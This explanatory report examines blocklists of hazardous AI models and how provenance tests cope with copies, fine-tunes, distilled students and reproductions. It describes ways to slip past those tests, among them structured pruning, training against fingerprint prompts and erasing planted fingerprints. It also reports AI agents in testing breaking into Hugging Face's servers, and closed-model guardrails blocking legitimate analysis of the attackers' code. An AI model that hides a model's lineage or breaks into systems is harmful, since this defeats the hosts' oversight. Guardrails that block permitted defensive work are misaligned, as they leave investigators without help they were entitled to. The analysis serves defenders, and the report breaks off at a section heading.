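# Distillation and retraining as ways around blocklists that track the lineage of hazardous AI models

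## What a list of banned models has to recognise

A blocklist of AI models tells hosts which models to refuse or remove. Hosts are services that store or serve model files for other people, including model hubs such as Hugging Face, where members upload models for others to download, and cloud providers that run models for their customers. The models at issue here are hazardous, meaning they could give serious help with grave harm, such as making biological weapons or carrying out a major cyberattack.

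A host applying a blocklist has to decide whether a new upload is a listed model under another name, a modified version of one, or something unrelated. Distillation and reproduction complicate that decision. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In reproduction, a developer trains a comparable model from scratch with public data, code and published methods. Either method can produce a model with some or all of the listed model's abilities without copying any part of that model's file.

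### Weights, architecture and access

A language model is a long calculation that takes in a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Its architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, what each layer does to the numbers it receives, and how the layers connect. Its weights are the numbers the layers use to do this, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this a very large number of times.

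Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, write a model as f with a subscript θ, where f is the architecture and θ the weights. This notation distinguishes similarity in architecture from similarity in weights. Two developers can use the same architecture and still end up with unrelated weights, because they started from different random numbers and trained on different text. If they use different architectures, their weights do not correspond number by number.

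When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the file that holds θ and a description of f. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, study it or train it further. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a current open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. They run on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. Customers see the outputs but never receive the file.

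Whether a model is open-weight or closed determines what its developer can still do after release. Anthropic can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Moonshot cannot do any of this for a copy of Kimi K3 that runs on someone else's machine. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because whoever holds the file can bypass them. Outsiders can still use a blocklist to make the file harder to find and download, but they cannot recall copies that people have already saved. When the hazardous model is closed, there is no public file for a blocklist to cover unless someone leaks it, but customers still receive outputs that could be used to train a student model.

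### What makes a model hazardous

A model is hazardous because of what it can do for someone who means harm, and developers already restrict some abilities for that reason. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models also block some requests that resemble an attempt to break into a system.

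Those cyber guardrails also show why the judgement is hard. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attackers' code, the guardrails on closed models blocked the work as if it were an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that it is dangerous to rely on closed models from the leading American companies in such an emergency. He has a commercial interest in open models, but even without his account, the episode shows that the ability that helps an intruder also helps the person investigating the intrusion. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar point in a July letter that urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. A blocklist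 is narrower than the prohibition they opposed, since it would leave most open models alone, but somebody would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to list.

### Files, lineages and capabilities

A list could identify banned models by their files, usually with an exact hash, a short code computed from a file's entire contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit code. Identical files always have the same code, whatever their names or locations, and two different files will in practice never share one, because there are about 10 to the power of 77 possible codes. A host can therefore check each upload against a list of banned codes without running the hazardous model. But any change to a file, such as compression that stores each weight with fewer digits, produces a different code, so the changed file no longer matches the list.

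Banning files by their hashes is an old technique that takes little computation. For Drupal, a system for running websites, the developer mfb wrote a module that lets an administrator block uploads of files with particular SHA-256 hashes. Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, already offers a service that computes SHA-256 and several other hashes of a model file, according to its *ModelHash* documentation.

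A list could instead ban whole lineages. A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its weights were copied and modified, so banning a lineage means banning a model and every model derived from it in this way. Uploaders do not always declare the parent model, so the host would need a provenance test, which checks whether two models are more similar than chance would explain.

A list could instead name capabilities. The host would then refuse any model able to give a specified kind of harmful help, wherever the model came from. The host would need a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do.

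A government, an industry body or a group of developers might draw up any of these lists, but hosts would have to apply it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices shape the misuse of video generators, holds developers responsible for creating a model and the platforms that distribute it responsible mainly for how accessible it is.

### Whether hosts keep such a list today

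No large host appears to run a list of banned weights for biological or cyber hazards. The hosts' public rules describe moderation that mostly starts with a complaint. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page describes user reports, which open a public discussion, as the route for dealing with a repository (the folder in which a member publishes a model). Hugging Face also forbids content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an archived copy from May 2026. That wording fits a model built for attacks, but it is much less clear how it applies to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at them.

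*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compares the checks that model-sharing platforms apply to uploads. Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub let any user upload, and Hugging Face scans the files for malware. OpenMMLab relies on human reviewers, while OpenCSG documents no malware scanning. A malware scan looks for code that would attack the computer of the person who downloads the model. It doesn't test whether the model's answers could help somebody build a weapon, so a hazardous model whose files contain no malware would pass.

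GitHub, which hosts software and some models, has a policy that is nearly the opposite of a permanent blocklist. When GitHub restricts a repository that attackers are using, it keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and it says it does not aim to permanently remove particular dual-use content or copies of it.

Hosts do ban individual models. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed leaving the model up with warnings and without its one-click features, but the staff, who had no content policy to go by, eventually blocked access altogether. GitHub had faced a harder case in 2019 with DeepNude, a program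 that produced fake nude images of women. After its creator withdrew it, other people reverse-engineered the model and posted their own versions, which GitHub removed. Gorwa and Veale still found several DeepNude copycats on GitHub in the autumn of 2023.

The best measurement of what happens after a ban also comes from image models, so it covers sexual and copyright-infringing material but no biological or cyber models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertise a use that the hubs' policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. Of these, 8,318 were on CivArchive, which indexes models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Civitai had already removed 997 of those 8,318 (12%), but people could still get them through CivArchive.

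Many of the files behind CivArchive's entries sat on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Four in five of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which matters because Hugging Face relies on users to notice and report problems. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how, when Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, members organised on Discord, a chat service, to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face. If Civitai had shared a list of hashes with Hugging Face, it could have caught any uploads that were unaltered copies, but neither company's published rules provide for such a list.

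### Model P and its four successors

To compare the three kinds of list, suppose that a developer releases the weights of a model P, evaluators find that it gives serious help with a biological weapon, and P goes on a blocklist. Four successors then appear on a hosting platform, all still able to give that help.

| Successor | How somebody makes it | Weights in common with P |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | Uploads P's file again, perhaps under a new name | All of them |
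| The fine-tune | Continues P's training on new text | Every weight starts at P's value and then shifts |
| The student | Trains a model with a different architecture on P's outputs | None |
| The reproduction | Trains a model from scratch on public data, without P or its outputs | None |

The copy and the fine-tune belong to P's lineage. The student and the reproduction do not, although P's outputs shaped the student. The reproduction would exist in the same form if nobody had ever released P. Nikolić and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less computing than training from scratch. To illustrate the scale of training from scratch, they note that Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 processors each to train its Llama 3 models.

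### Counting a check's mistakes

Any check that a host runs will flag some models it should pass (false positives), such as a harmless translation model mistaken for a version of P, and pass some models it should flag (false negatives).

Precision is the share of flagged models that the check was right to flag. Recall is the share of the models it should have flagged that it did flag. Suppose the host receives 1,000 uploads, consisting of the four successors and 996 harmless models unrelated to P. The check flags the copy, the fine-tune, the student and two of the harmless models. Three of the five flags are right, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The check found three of the four successors, so recall is 3/4, or 75%.

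Precision and recall both depend on what the host wanted to catch. If it wanted only models that share weights with P, the student becomes a third false positive and the reproduction no longer counts as a miss. The same five flags then give a precision of 2/5, or 40%, and a recall of 100%. A high score for a check therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the four successors its designers counted as targets.

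Nikolić and colleagues report that, on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the parent links their provenance test identified were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of true descendants (recall). The models they tested for a parent had been made by fine-tuning or a similarly light modification, so these figures don't show how well the test would work on the student or the reproduction.

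Precision also falls when the models a host is looking for are rare, as they would be on a large hub. Suppose a check catches 90% of P's successors and wrongly flags 1% of other models. In a trial with 100 successors and 100 unrelated models, it would flag 90 successors and one unrelated model, a precision of about 99%. On a hub with 100 successors among 100,000 models, the same check would flag 90 successors and 999 unrelated models, a precision of about 8%. Because most of the flagged models would be unrelated to P, the host could not simply delete them all. It would need a second, more careful test for about 1,100 models.

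## How tests find a shared ancestor

A fine-tune of model P starts from P's weights and usually ends close to them, because its maker wants to keep what P can do. Moving the weights far enough to hide the parent would take nearly as much computing as training a new model.

A fine-tuned model keeps many details of its parent that nobody chose, such as its wrong answers to exam questions and the word it uses when several would fit. Provenance tests look for these details. A model hub holds the uploaded file, so it can inspect the weights. It can also run the model and record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a prompt. Someone investigating a chatbot on another company's servers can usually only send prompts and read the answers.

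### Comparing weights

The most direct test lines up two models' weights and measures how well they match. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, describe two scores of this kind. PCS treats each model's weights as a list of numbers, a, and compares it with the other model's list, b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

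Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The score is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. The other score, ICS, compares quantities that stay the same when the units inside a layer are reordered, because reordering them changes the file but not what the model does.

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for public models descended from Meta's Llama-2-7B. The table gives some of the results for five of these models, along with scores from REEF and AttnDiff, which use activations instead of weights. Because all five share this ancestor, a good test should give each a score close to 1. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

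| What the makers did to Llama-2-7B | PCS | ICS | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on 5 million tokens about finance | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Trained it further on 13 billion tokens for Chinese | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Trained it further on 700 billion tokens for mathematics | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Set many individual weights to zero | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
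| Removed whole parts, leaving 1.3 billion weights | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 | 0.994 |

The weight scores stay high after ordinary fine-tuning. They drop sharply after very long further training, which moves the weights a long way, and after structured pruning, which removes whole parts of the network such as layers or attention heads. After structured pruning, the two models' lists of weights no longer correspond entry by entry, and PCS fell to zero for all six structurally pruned models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Pruning that only sets individual weights to zero keeps the list in its old shape, so PCS stayed above 0.95. Merging models by combining their weights also had little effect, with PCS at 0.998 or more between the merged models and their parents.

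A score of 0.5 is not reliable evidence of a shared ancestor, because unrelated models don't always score near zero. Zhang and colleagues also scored 33 unrelated models, and their precision figures imply that seven of them had a PCS of at least 0.5. A host that lowered its threshold far enough to catch the mathematics model would also flag those seven.

### Comparing activations

Activations are harder to compare than weights, because two models may use different numbers of units per layer. REEF gets around this by giving both models the same prompts and asking whether they group the prompts in the same way. For each model it builds a table, K or L, showing how similar the activations for each prompt are to those for every other prompt. It then compares the two tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

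CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC is higher when high and low entries fall in the same places in both tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and in REEF a score below 0.5 suggests that the models are unrelated.

Tang and colleagues found that a high CKA score can be misleading as evidence of descent. They generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got a CKA score of 0.976. CKA compares the similarities between samples in one set with those in the other. With so many numbers per sample, each sample resembled little besides itself, so the pattern of similarities was nearly the same in both sets. A corrected version of the formula lowered the score to 0.001.

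The correction did not solve the second problem. Tang and colleagues used the corrected formula to compare seven models trained from scratch, either by different teams or by the same team in separate runs. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46, so training accounted for much of the similarity. Models trained on similar text for similar tasks seem to group prompts in similar ways. In one case, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.685 against Alibaba's separately trained Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned descendant.

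REEF did much better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The related models in those tests all descended from a single parent, whereas Tang and colleagues tested a mix of seven families, three of them from Alibaba. A model hub is more like that mix, since it stores many families and often several generations from one developer.

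AttnDiff, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The test uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it subtracts one prompt's attention patterns from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of the main changes. The 60 sets of values form the model's fingerprint. The test then compares two models' fingerprints using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity.

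AttnDiff's scores stayed high where those of the weight tests fell sharply. Fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.985, pruned ones at least 0.987 and models merged by weights at least 0.956. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated families in one comparison, but their wider test of 36 related and 33 unrelated models separated the two groups less clearly. With the threshold at 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 related models but also flagged eight unrelated ones, as its precision of 82% implies. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false alarm but missed eight related models, so a host would have to choose which kind of error to accept.

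Zhang and colleagues also tried to lower a suspect model's AttnDiff score by training it. The score fell on the prompts used in that training but stayed near 0.99 on new ones, so they recommend keeping a private set of prompts and replacing any that leak. They tested one pair of models with a small training budget, and they say the result does not establish resistance to a more determined effort.

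In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed a different fingerprint, TrFP. Each layer of a language model changes the activations it receives and passes them on. TrFP records how large the change is at each layer, how it differs from the change at neighbouring layers, and how far the activations have moved from where they began. Two models can end up grouping prompts alike through different steps. To illustrate this, Tang and colleagues drew the paths of 56 models from seven families on a two-dimensional map. Different families generally followed separate paths, and the paths of derived models stayed near those of their parents. They report that TrFP survives fine-tuning, pruning, merging and compression, and that a fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes. A host would therefore need little storage to keep one for every listed model, but the evidence so far comes from TrFP's developers.

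### Testing a model by its next word

The test by Nikolić and colleagues needs only the models' answers. They send two models the same unfinished sentences and count how often both continue with the same token. The sentences are 5 to 20 words long and open-ended, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A sentence like "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model would continue with "be".

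If f is the suspected parent, g the model under test and x₁ to x_T the T prompts, the agreement rate is

μ = (number of prompts xⱼ on which f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)) / T

Each model outputs its most probable token, so its answers involve no randomness. The rate μ means little alone, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often g agrees with each of several control models, which should resemble f in purpose and ability but cannot be g's ancestors. For a French coding model, the best controls would be other French coding models.

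The test then asks whether g agrees with f more often than with every control, by a wider margin than the choice of prompts could explain. For each control i, with agreement rate μᵢ, a z-test divides the lead by its expected random variation. The usual formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √( μ(1−μ)/T + μᵢ(1−μᵢ)/T )

In an example with invented numbers, a host suspects that an upload is a fine-tune of P and sends it 1,000 prompts. The upload agrees with P on 620 of them and with the closest control on 480. The lead is 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14 and the expected variation is about 0.022, so z, the lead divided by the variation, is about 6.4. If the upload were no closer to P than to the control, a lead that large would turn up about once in ten billion trials. If the upload is instead the student that trained on P's outputs, and it agrees with P on 490 prompts and with the control on 480, z is about 0.4. A lead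 that size would turn up by luck about one time in three, so the host has no reason to connect the student to P.

The host makes one comparison for each control, and each comparison adds a chance of a misleading result by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the probabilities (p-values) from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, or 0.005, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. The test finds a match only if all ten pass.

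A hub would rarely know which listed model to suspect, so the main version of the test takes a set of candidate parents. It finds the model closest to g among the candidates and the controls. If that model is a control, the test reports no match. Otherwise, it reports a match only if the closest candidate is closer to g than every other model by a significant margin.

### How well next-word agreement works

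Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on Hugging Face. One has ten pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights) and ten fine-tunes of each, as declared by their uploaders. The other began with the 1,000 most downloaded models below 1 billion parameters, some as small as 30 million. After removing non-English and poor-quality models, they had 608 and found 383 parent–child pairs among them. They identified some pairs from weaker evidence than an uploader's declaration, such as similar names or weights.

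With 3,000 prompts per model, recall was 89% on the larger models and 82% on the smaller ones. Using fewer prompts shows how the two kinds of mistake trade off:

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

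More prompts let the test detect smaller leads. In the invented example, P's lead over the closest control must be about 3.7 percentage points to be significant with 1,000 prompts, and about 2.1 points with 3,000. Adding prompts therefore finds more true descendants, but it also flags models that resemble each other for other reasons. The student's one-point lead would become significant with about 13,500 prompts, but the host would still not know whether it came from P's outputs or from ordinary similarity in training text.

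Recall also has a ceiling, because the test cannot identify the true parent when another model is more similar. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones. Two models can also be very similar when neither descends from the other. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of an early OpenAI model, were not derived from each other, yet they gave the same next token 64% of the time, against an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models. The 64% figure is higher than the 62% that seemed to be strong evidence against P in the invented example.

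The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. Controls that are too different from the suspected parent make ordinary resemblance look like descent. If some controls descend from the same parent without the tester knowing, they raise the baseline and hide a real match.

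All these figures rely on the assumption that the person who modified the model was not trying to escape the test. Nikolić and colleagues say so and leave deliberate disguise for later work. The assumption is reasonable for a company checking which of its products use a flawed model, but less reasonable for a blocklist, since somebody uploading a banned model has a reason to hide where it came from.

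### Testing a model by its mistakes

The result of a test that counts matching words depends on how the prompt is formatted. Chat models usually read each message wrapped in extra formatting, while base models read the raw text. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, re-ran the next-word test both ways. When every model read raw text, the test's AUC was 0.988. When each model read prompts in its recommended format, the AUC fell to 0.556, little better than guessing. A hub that runs the uploaded file can use raw text throughout, but somebody testing a chatbot through its public interface often cannot.

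Stemma gets around the formatting by using multiple-choice questions, where a model's choice can be compared however it words its reply. It draws 3,000 questions from a standard set of exam questions and asks the listed model each one four times, moving the options to a different letter each time. It keeps questions on which the model picks the same wrong option consistently and by a clear margin, and which an unrelated model rarely answers the same way. Shared correct answers say little about descent because any capable model gives them. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint, and a suspect model's score is

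A = (answers that match the listed model's choice) / (40 questions × 4 orderings)

How the questions are chosen makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 32, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen2.5-7B on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is about what guessing among four options would give.

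Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven family groups, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and six other variants, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed models. They compared 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The AUC was 0.967, and with the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related ones. On a second benchmark, where the same models ran with different instructions and settings, the AUC was 0.995. Building the fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, and checking one suspect against one listed model then took 38 seconds on a single graphics processor.

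The benchmark did not include pruned models, and Zhang and colleagues do not consider an uploader who knows which questions to expect and trains the model to answer them differently. They also say that a Stemma score should not be the only basis for enforcement and should be read alongside licences, documentation and development records.

### Testing for the order of the training data

Two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons, which can mislead similarity tests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing for a pattern that an unrelated model could match only by luck. Developers usually shuffle their training data into a random order, and a model tends to remember later examples better than earlier ones, so what it remembers best reflects that order. The name comes from the palimpsest,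 a parchment scraped and reused that still carries traces of the older writing.

The developer of P takes a sample of its training examples and notes the position of each in the training run. It then measures how probable the suspect model considers each example, and calculates ρ, the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the positions. Spearman's method ranks both lists and checks how closely the rankings agree. If the suspect has no connection to P's training run, there is no reason for ρ to differ from zero, whatever text it trained on, because the order was random. The developer can then turn ρ into an exact probability of a false alarm, using

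t = ρ × √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

where n is the number of examples. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make them reliable. A correlation of 0.02 over 100,000 examples gives a t of about 6.3, nearly as strong as P's lead in the invented example.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. For 25 of the 29 Pythia fine-tunes, the false-alarm probability was one in a hundred million or less. It was below one in ten thousand for all 12 OLMo fine-tunes, and below one in ten trillion for nine of them. The other four Pythia fine-tunes were all small models, and the three weakest results came from models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The fine-tunes included models made by averaging the weights of several others, but no pruned models.

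The test also found a labelling mistake. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on a large text collection and one on the same collection with duplicates removed. The documentation lists the 2.8-billion-parameter model under the second version, but the model matched the training order of the first, with a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and did not match the order of the second. Researchers often use this model to study how training works. A host that trusted the documentation would have recorded the wrong training run.

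The drawback is that someone has to supply the ordered training data, which developers may be reluctant to publish because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer can run the test privately, but a host would then have to trust the developer's report of the result.

### Planted fingerprints

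A developer can also add an identifying feature on purpose before releasing a model. It might train the model to recite a random string in reply to a secret prompt, or write a pattern into the weights. A host can test for the string with one query, and if a derived model still recites it, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A developer has to plant a fingerprint before releasing a model, because it cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Evaluators, however, may find the hazard only after release. Planting a fingerprint can also make the model slightly worse. Nikolić and colleagues point out that planted fingerprints often have limited resistance to ordinary customisation, and Zhang and colleagues note that targeted methods can erase the secret-prompt kind. A missing fingerprint therefore doesn't show that a model is unrelated to P. Planted fingerprints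 suit a developer that expects trouble and cooperates with hosts.

### Which models count as relatives

The accuracy figures for these tests depend on which pairs of models their designers marked as related. Models trained from scratch are labelled the same way across the benchmarks, but distilled models are not.

| Test | Models trained separately from scratch | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word agreement | Unrelated, and used as controls | Counts one as a pre-trained model in its own right |
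| Stemma | Unrelated, even from the same developer | Related to the model whose weights they started from |
| Training order | Unrelated, even on nearly the same data | Not tested |
| AttnDiff | Unrelated | Named as a disguise for a copied model, but missing from the 36 related models in the main accuracy test |
| TrFP | Unrelated | Grouped with a family as one of its variants |

The distilled model in the first row is DistilGPT-2, a smaller model that Hugging Face distilled from GPT-2. Nikolić and colleagues list it among their pre-trained models, so a failure to connect it to GPT-2 does not count as a miss in their benchmark.

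One model in Stemma's benchmark is a version of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, that somebody trained further on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues place it in the Mistral family because its weights came from there. If a blocklist contained the DeepSeek model but not Mistral-7B, the correct Stemma result for this model would be no match. If the list contained Mistral-7B, the model would match because of its Mistral weights, regardless of what it learned from DeepSeek.

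One model in AttnDiff's merging tests, FuseLLM-7B, suggests that the method may be able to detect a teacher. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and trained on the combined predictions of that model and two others, OpenLLaMA and MPT. PCS, which compares weights, gave it scores of 0.02 and 0.00 against the other two, while AttnDiff gave 0.80 and 0.79. Zhang and colleagues present the AttnDiff scores as success in finding all the sources. A host using a threshold of 0.25 would flag FuseLLM-7B as a relative of MPT even though the two share no weights. But one model is weak evidence that AttnDiff can detect a teacher, because eight unrelated models also passed that threshold. Tests built specifically for distillation are a better source of evidence.

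The training-order test checks whether a suspect model is statistically independent of P's training run. A student that learned from P's outputs is not independent, because those outputs depend on that run, so a match would be correct by the test's own definition. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test only on models that inherited weights, so their results don't show whether enough trace of the training order would survive in the student for the test to detect it.

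All five tests classify the reproduction as unrelated to P, which is correct if the question is where its weights came from. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models of the same size trained on nearly the same text in different orders, which is about as close as a reproduction can get. The one trained separately showed almost no correlation with the other's training order. That result would be accurate, but a host could not use it to determine whether the upload could help somebody make a weapon.

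## What distillation passes from one model to another

Companies distil their own large models because smaller models that imitate them are faster and cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as legitimate and widely used, though most of the post concerns Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude without permission. The training works the same way whether or not the teacher's developer agrees to it, and it works on hazardous models too. The danger a student poses depends on which of its teacher's properties it acquires.

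### Training on text and training on probabilities

The developer sends the teacher prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's closed model o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the project while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which appeared in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

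Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number, the loss, that measures how far its predictions are from the target. When the target is the teacher's text, the loss is

L(text) = −(1/N) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_N)]

Here y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p(yₙ) is the probability the student assigns to the nth token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Developers use the same loss to train models on books and web pages, so distillation from text needs no special software.

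An older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) credits it to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and training on a teacher's generated text to Kim and Rush in 2016. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The student's loss at that position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

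L(prob) = sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly.

In an example with invented numbers, the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student's probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are about 0.53, −0.12 and −0.04, which add up to 0.37. If the developer has only one sampled answer, it will probably be "Canberra", and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training on that answer pushes the student towards Canberra, but the developer can't tell from it that the teacher ranked Sydney above Melbourne. Estimating the 7% and the 3% would take many samples.

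A teacher model's output probabilities contain much more information than text of the same length. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how a preference for a particular animal passes from teacher to student, using Pythia models. These have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so each position supplied 50,304 numbers instead of one token. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000, and students that learned from probabilities needed fewer training steps than students that learned from text.

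But a developer can get all those probabilities only by running the teacher or using a service that returns them. Anyone who has downloaded P can compute them. Customers of a closed model generally receive text, so a student of that model usually has to learn from text.

### Why no weights pass to the student

When a developer trains a student model on a teacher's text answers, the student gets nothing else from the teacher. The developer no longer needs access to the teacher once it has saved the answers. The student's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, processes the answers, so it doesn't matter if the teacher treats "Canberra" as one token and the student treats it as two. Training then changes the student's own weights, so the two models can differ completely in architecture and in the number and values of their weights.

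Training on probabilities is more restrictive, because the loss compares the two models token by token. If the vocabularies differ, token number 4,217 may be "river" in one model and a comma in the other. For models from different families, Tang, Anand and Paulo calculated the loss only over tokens that had the same number in both vocabularies. The two models can still have different architectures, and the student doesn't receive any of the teacher's weights.

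The student has to start from some set of weights. A developer can start from random numbers, but starting from an open model that has already learned grammar and facts, as the Shanghai researchers did, takes much less computing. Their model belongs to Qwen's lineage because its weights came from Qwen, just as the Mistral model trained on DeepSeek's outputs belongs to Mistral's. A blocklist of o1 and its descendants would therefore not cover the Shanghai model.

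### Teachers that grade answers or write tasks

A teacher can also help train a student by scoring the student's own output, without supplying text for it to copy. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A stronger model can act as the teacher by marking each attempt against a list of criteria.

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of tasks whose answers a program or a model can check. A strong model can write the tasks, the solutions and the tests. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese developer Zhipu used Claude to do all of this and to score and filter training data. It also alleges that Xiaomi had Claude generate both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model. Published research describes milder versions. According to Reuters,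 Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

| What the teacher supplies | Access the developer needs | Does the student need a matching vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Sending prompts and reading replies | No |
| Next-token probabilities | The weights, or a service that returns probabilities | Yes, for the tokens the loss compares |
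| Scores, tasks or tests | Sending prompts and reading replies | No |

It is harder to define what a student model gets from its teacher when the teacher only scores the student's attempts. The student still acquires some of its skill from the teacher, even though the teacher wrote none of the training text. Most developers would call this distillation, but a rule that defined distillation as training on another model's answers would not cover it.

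### How close students come to their teachers

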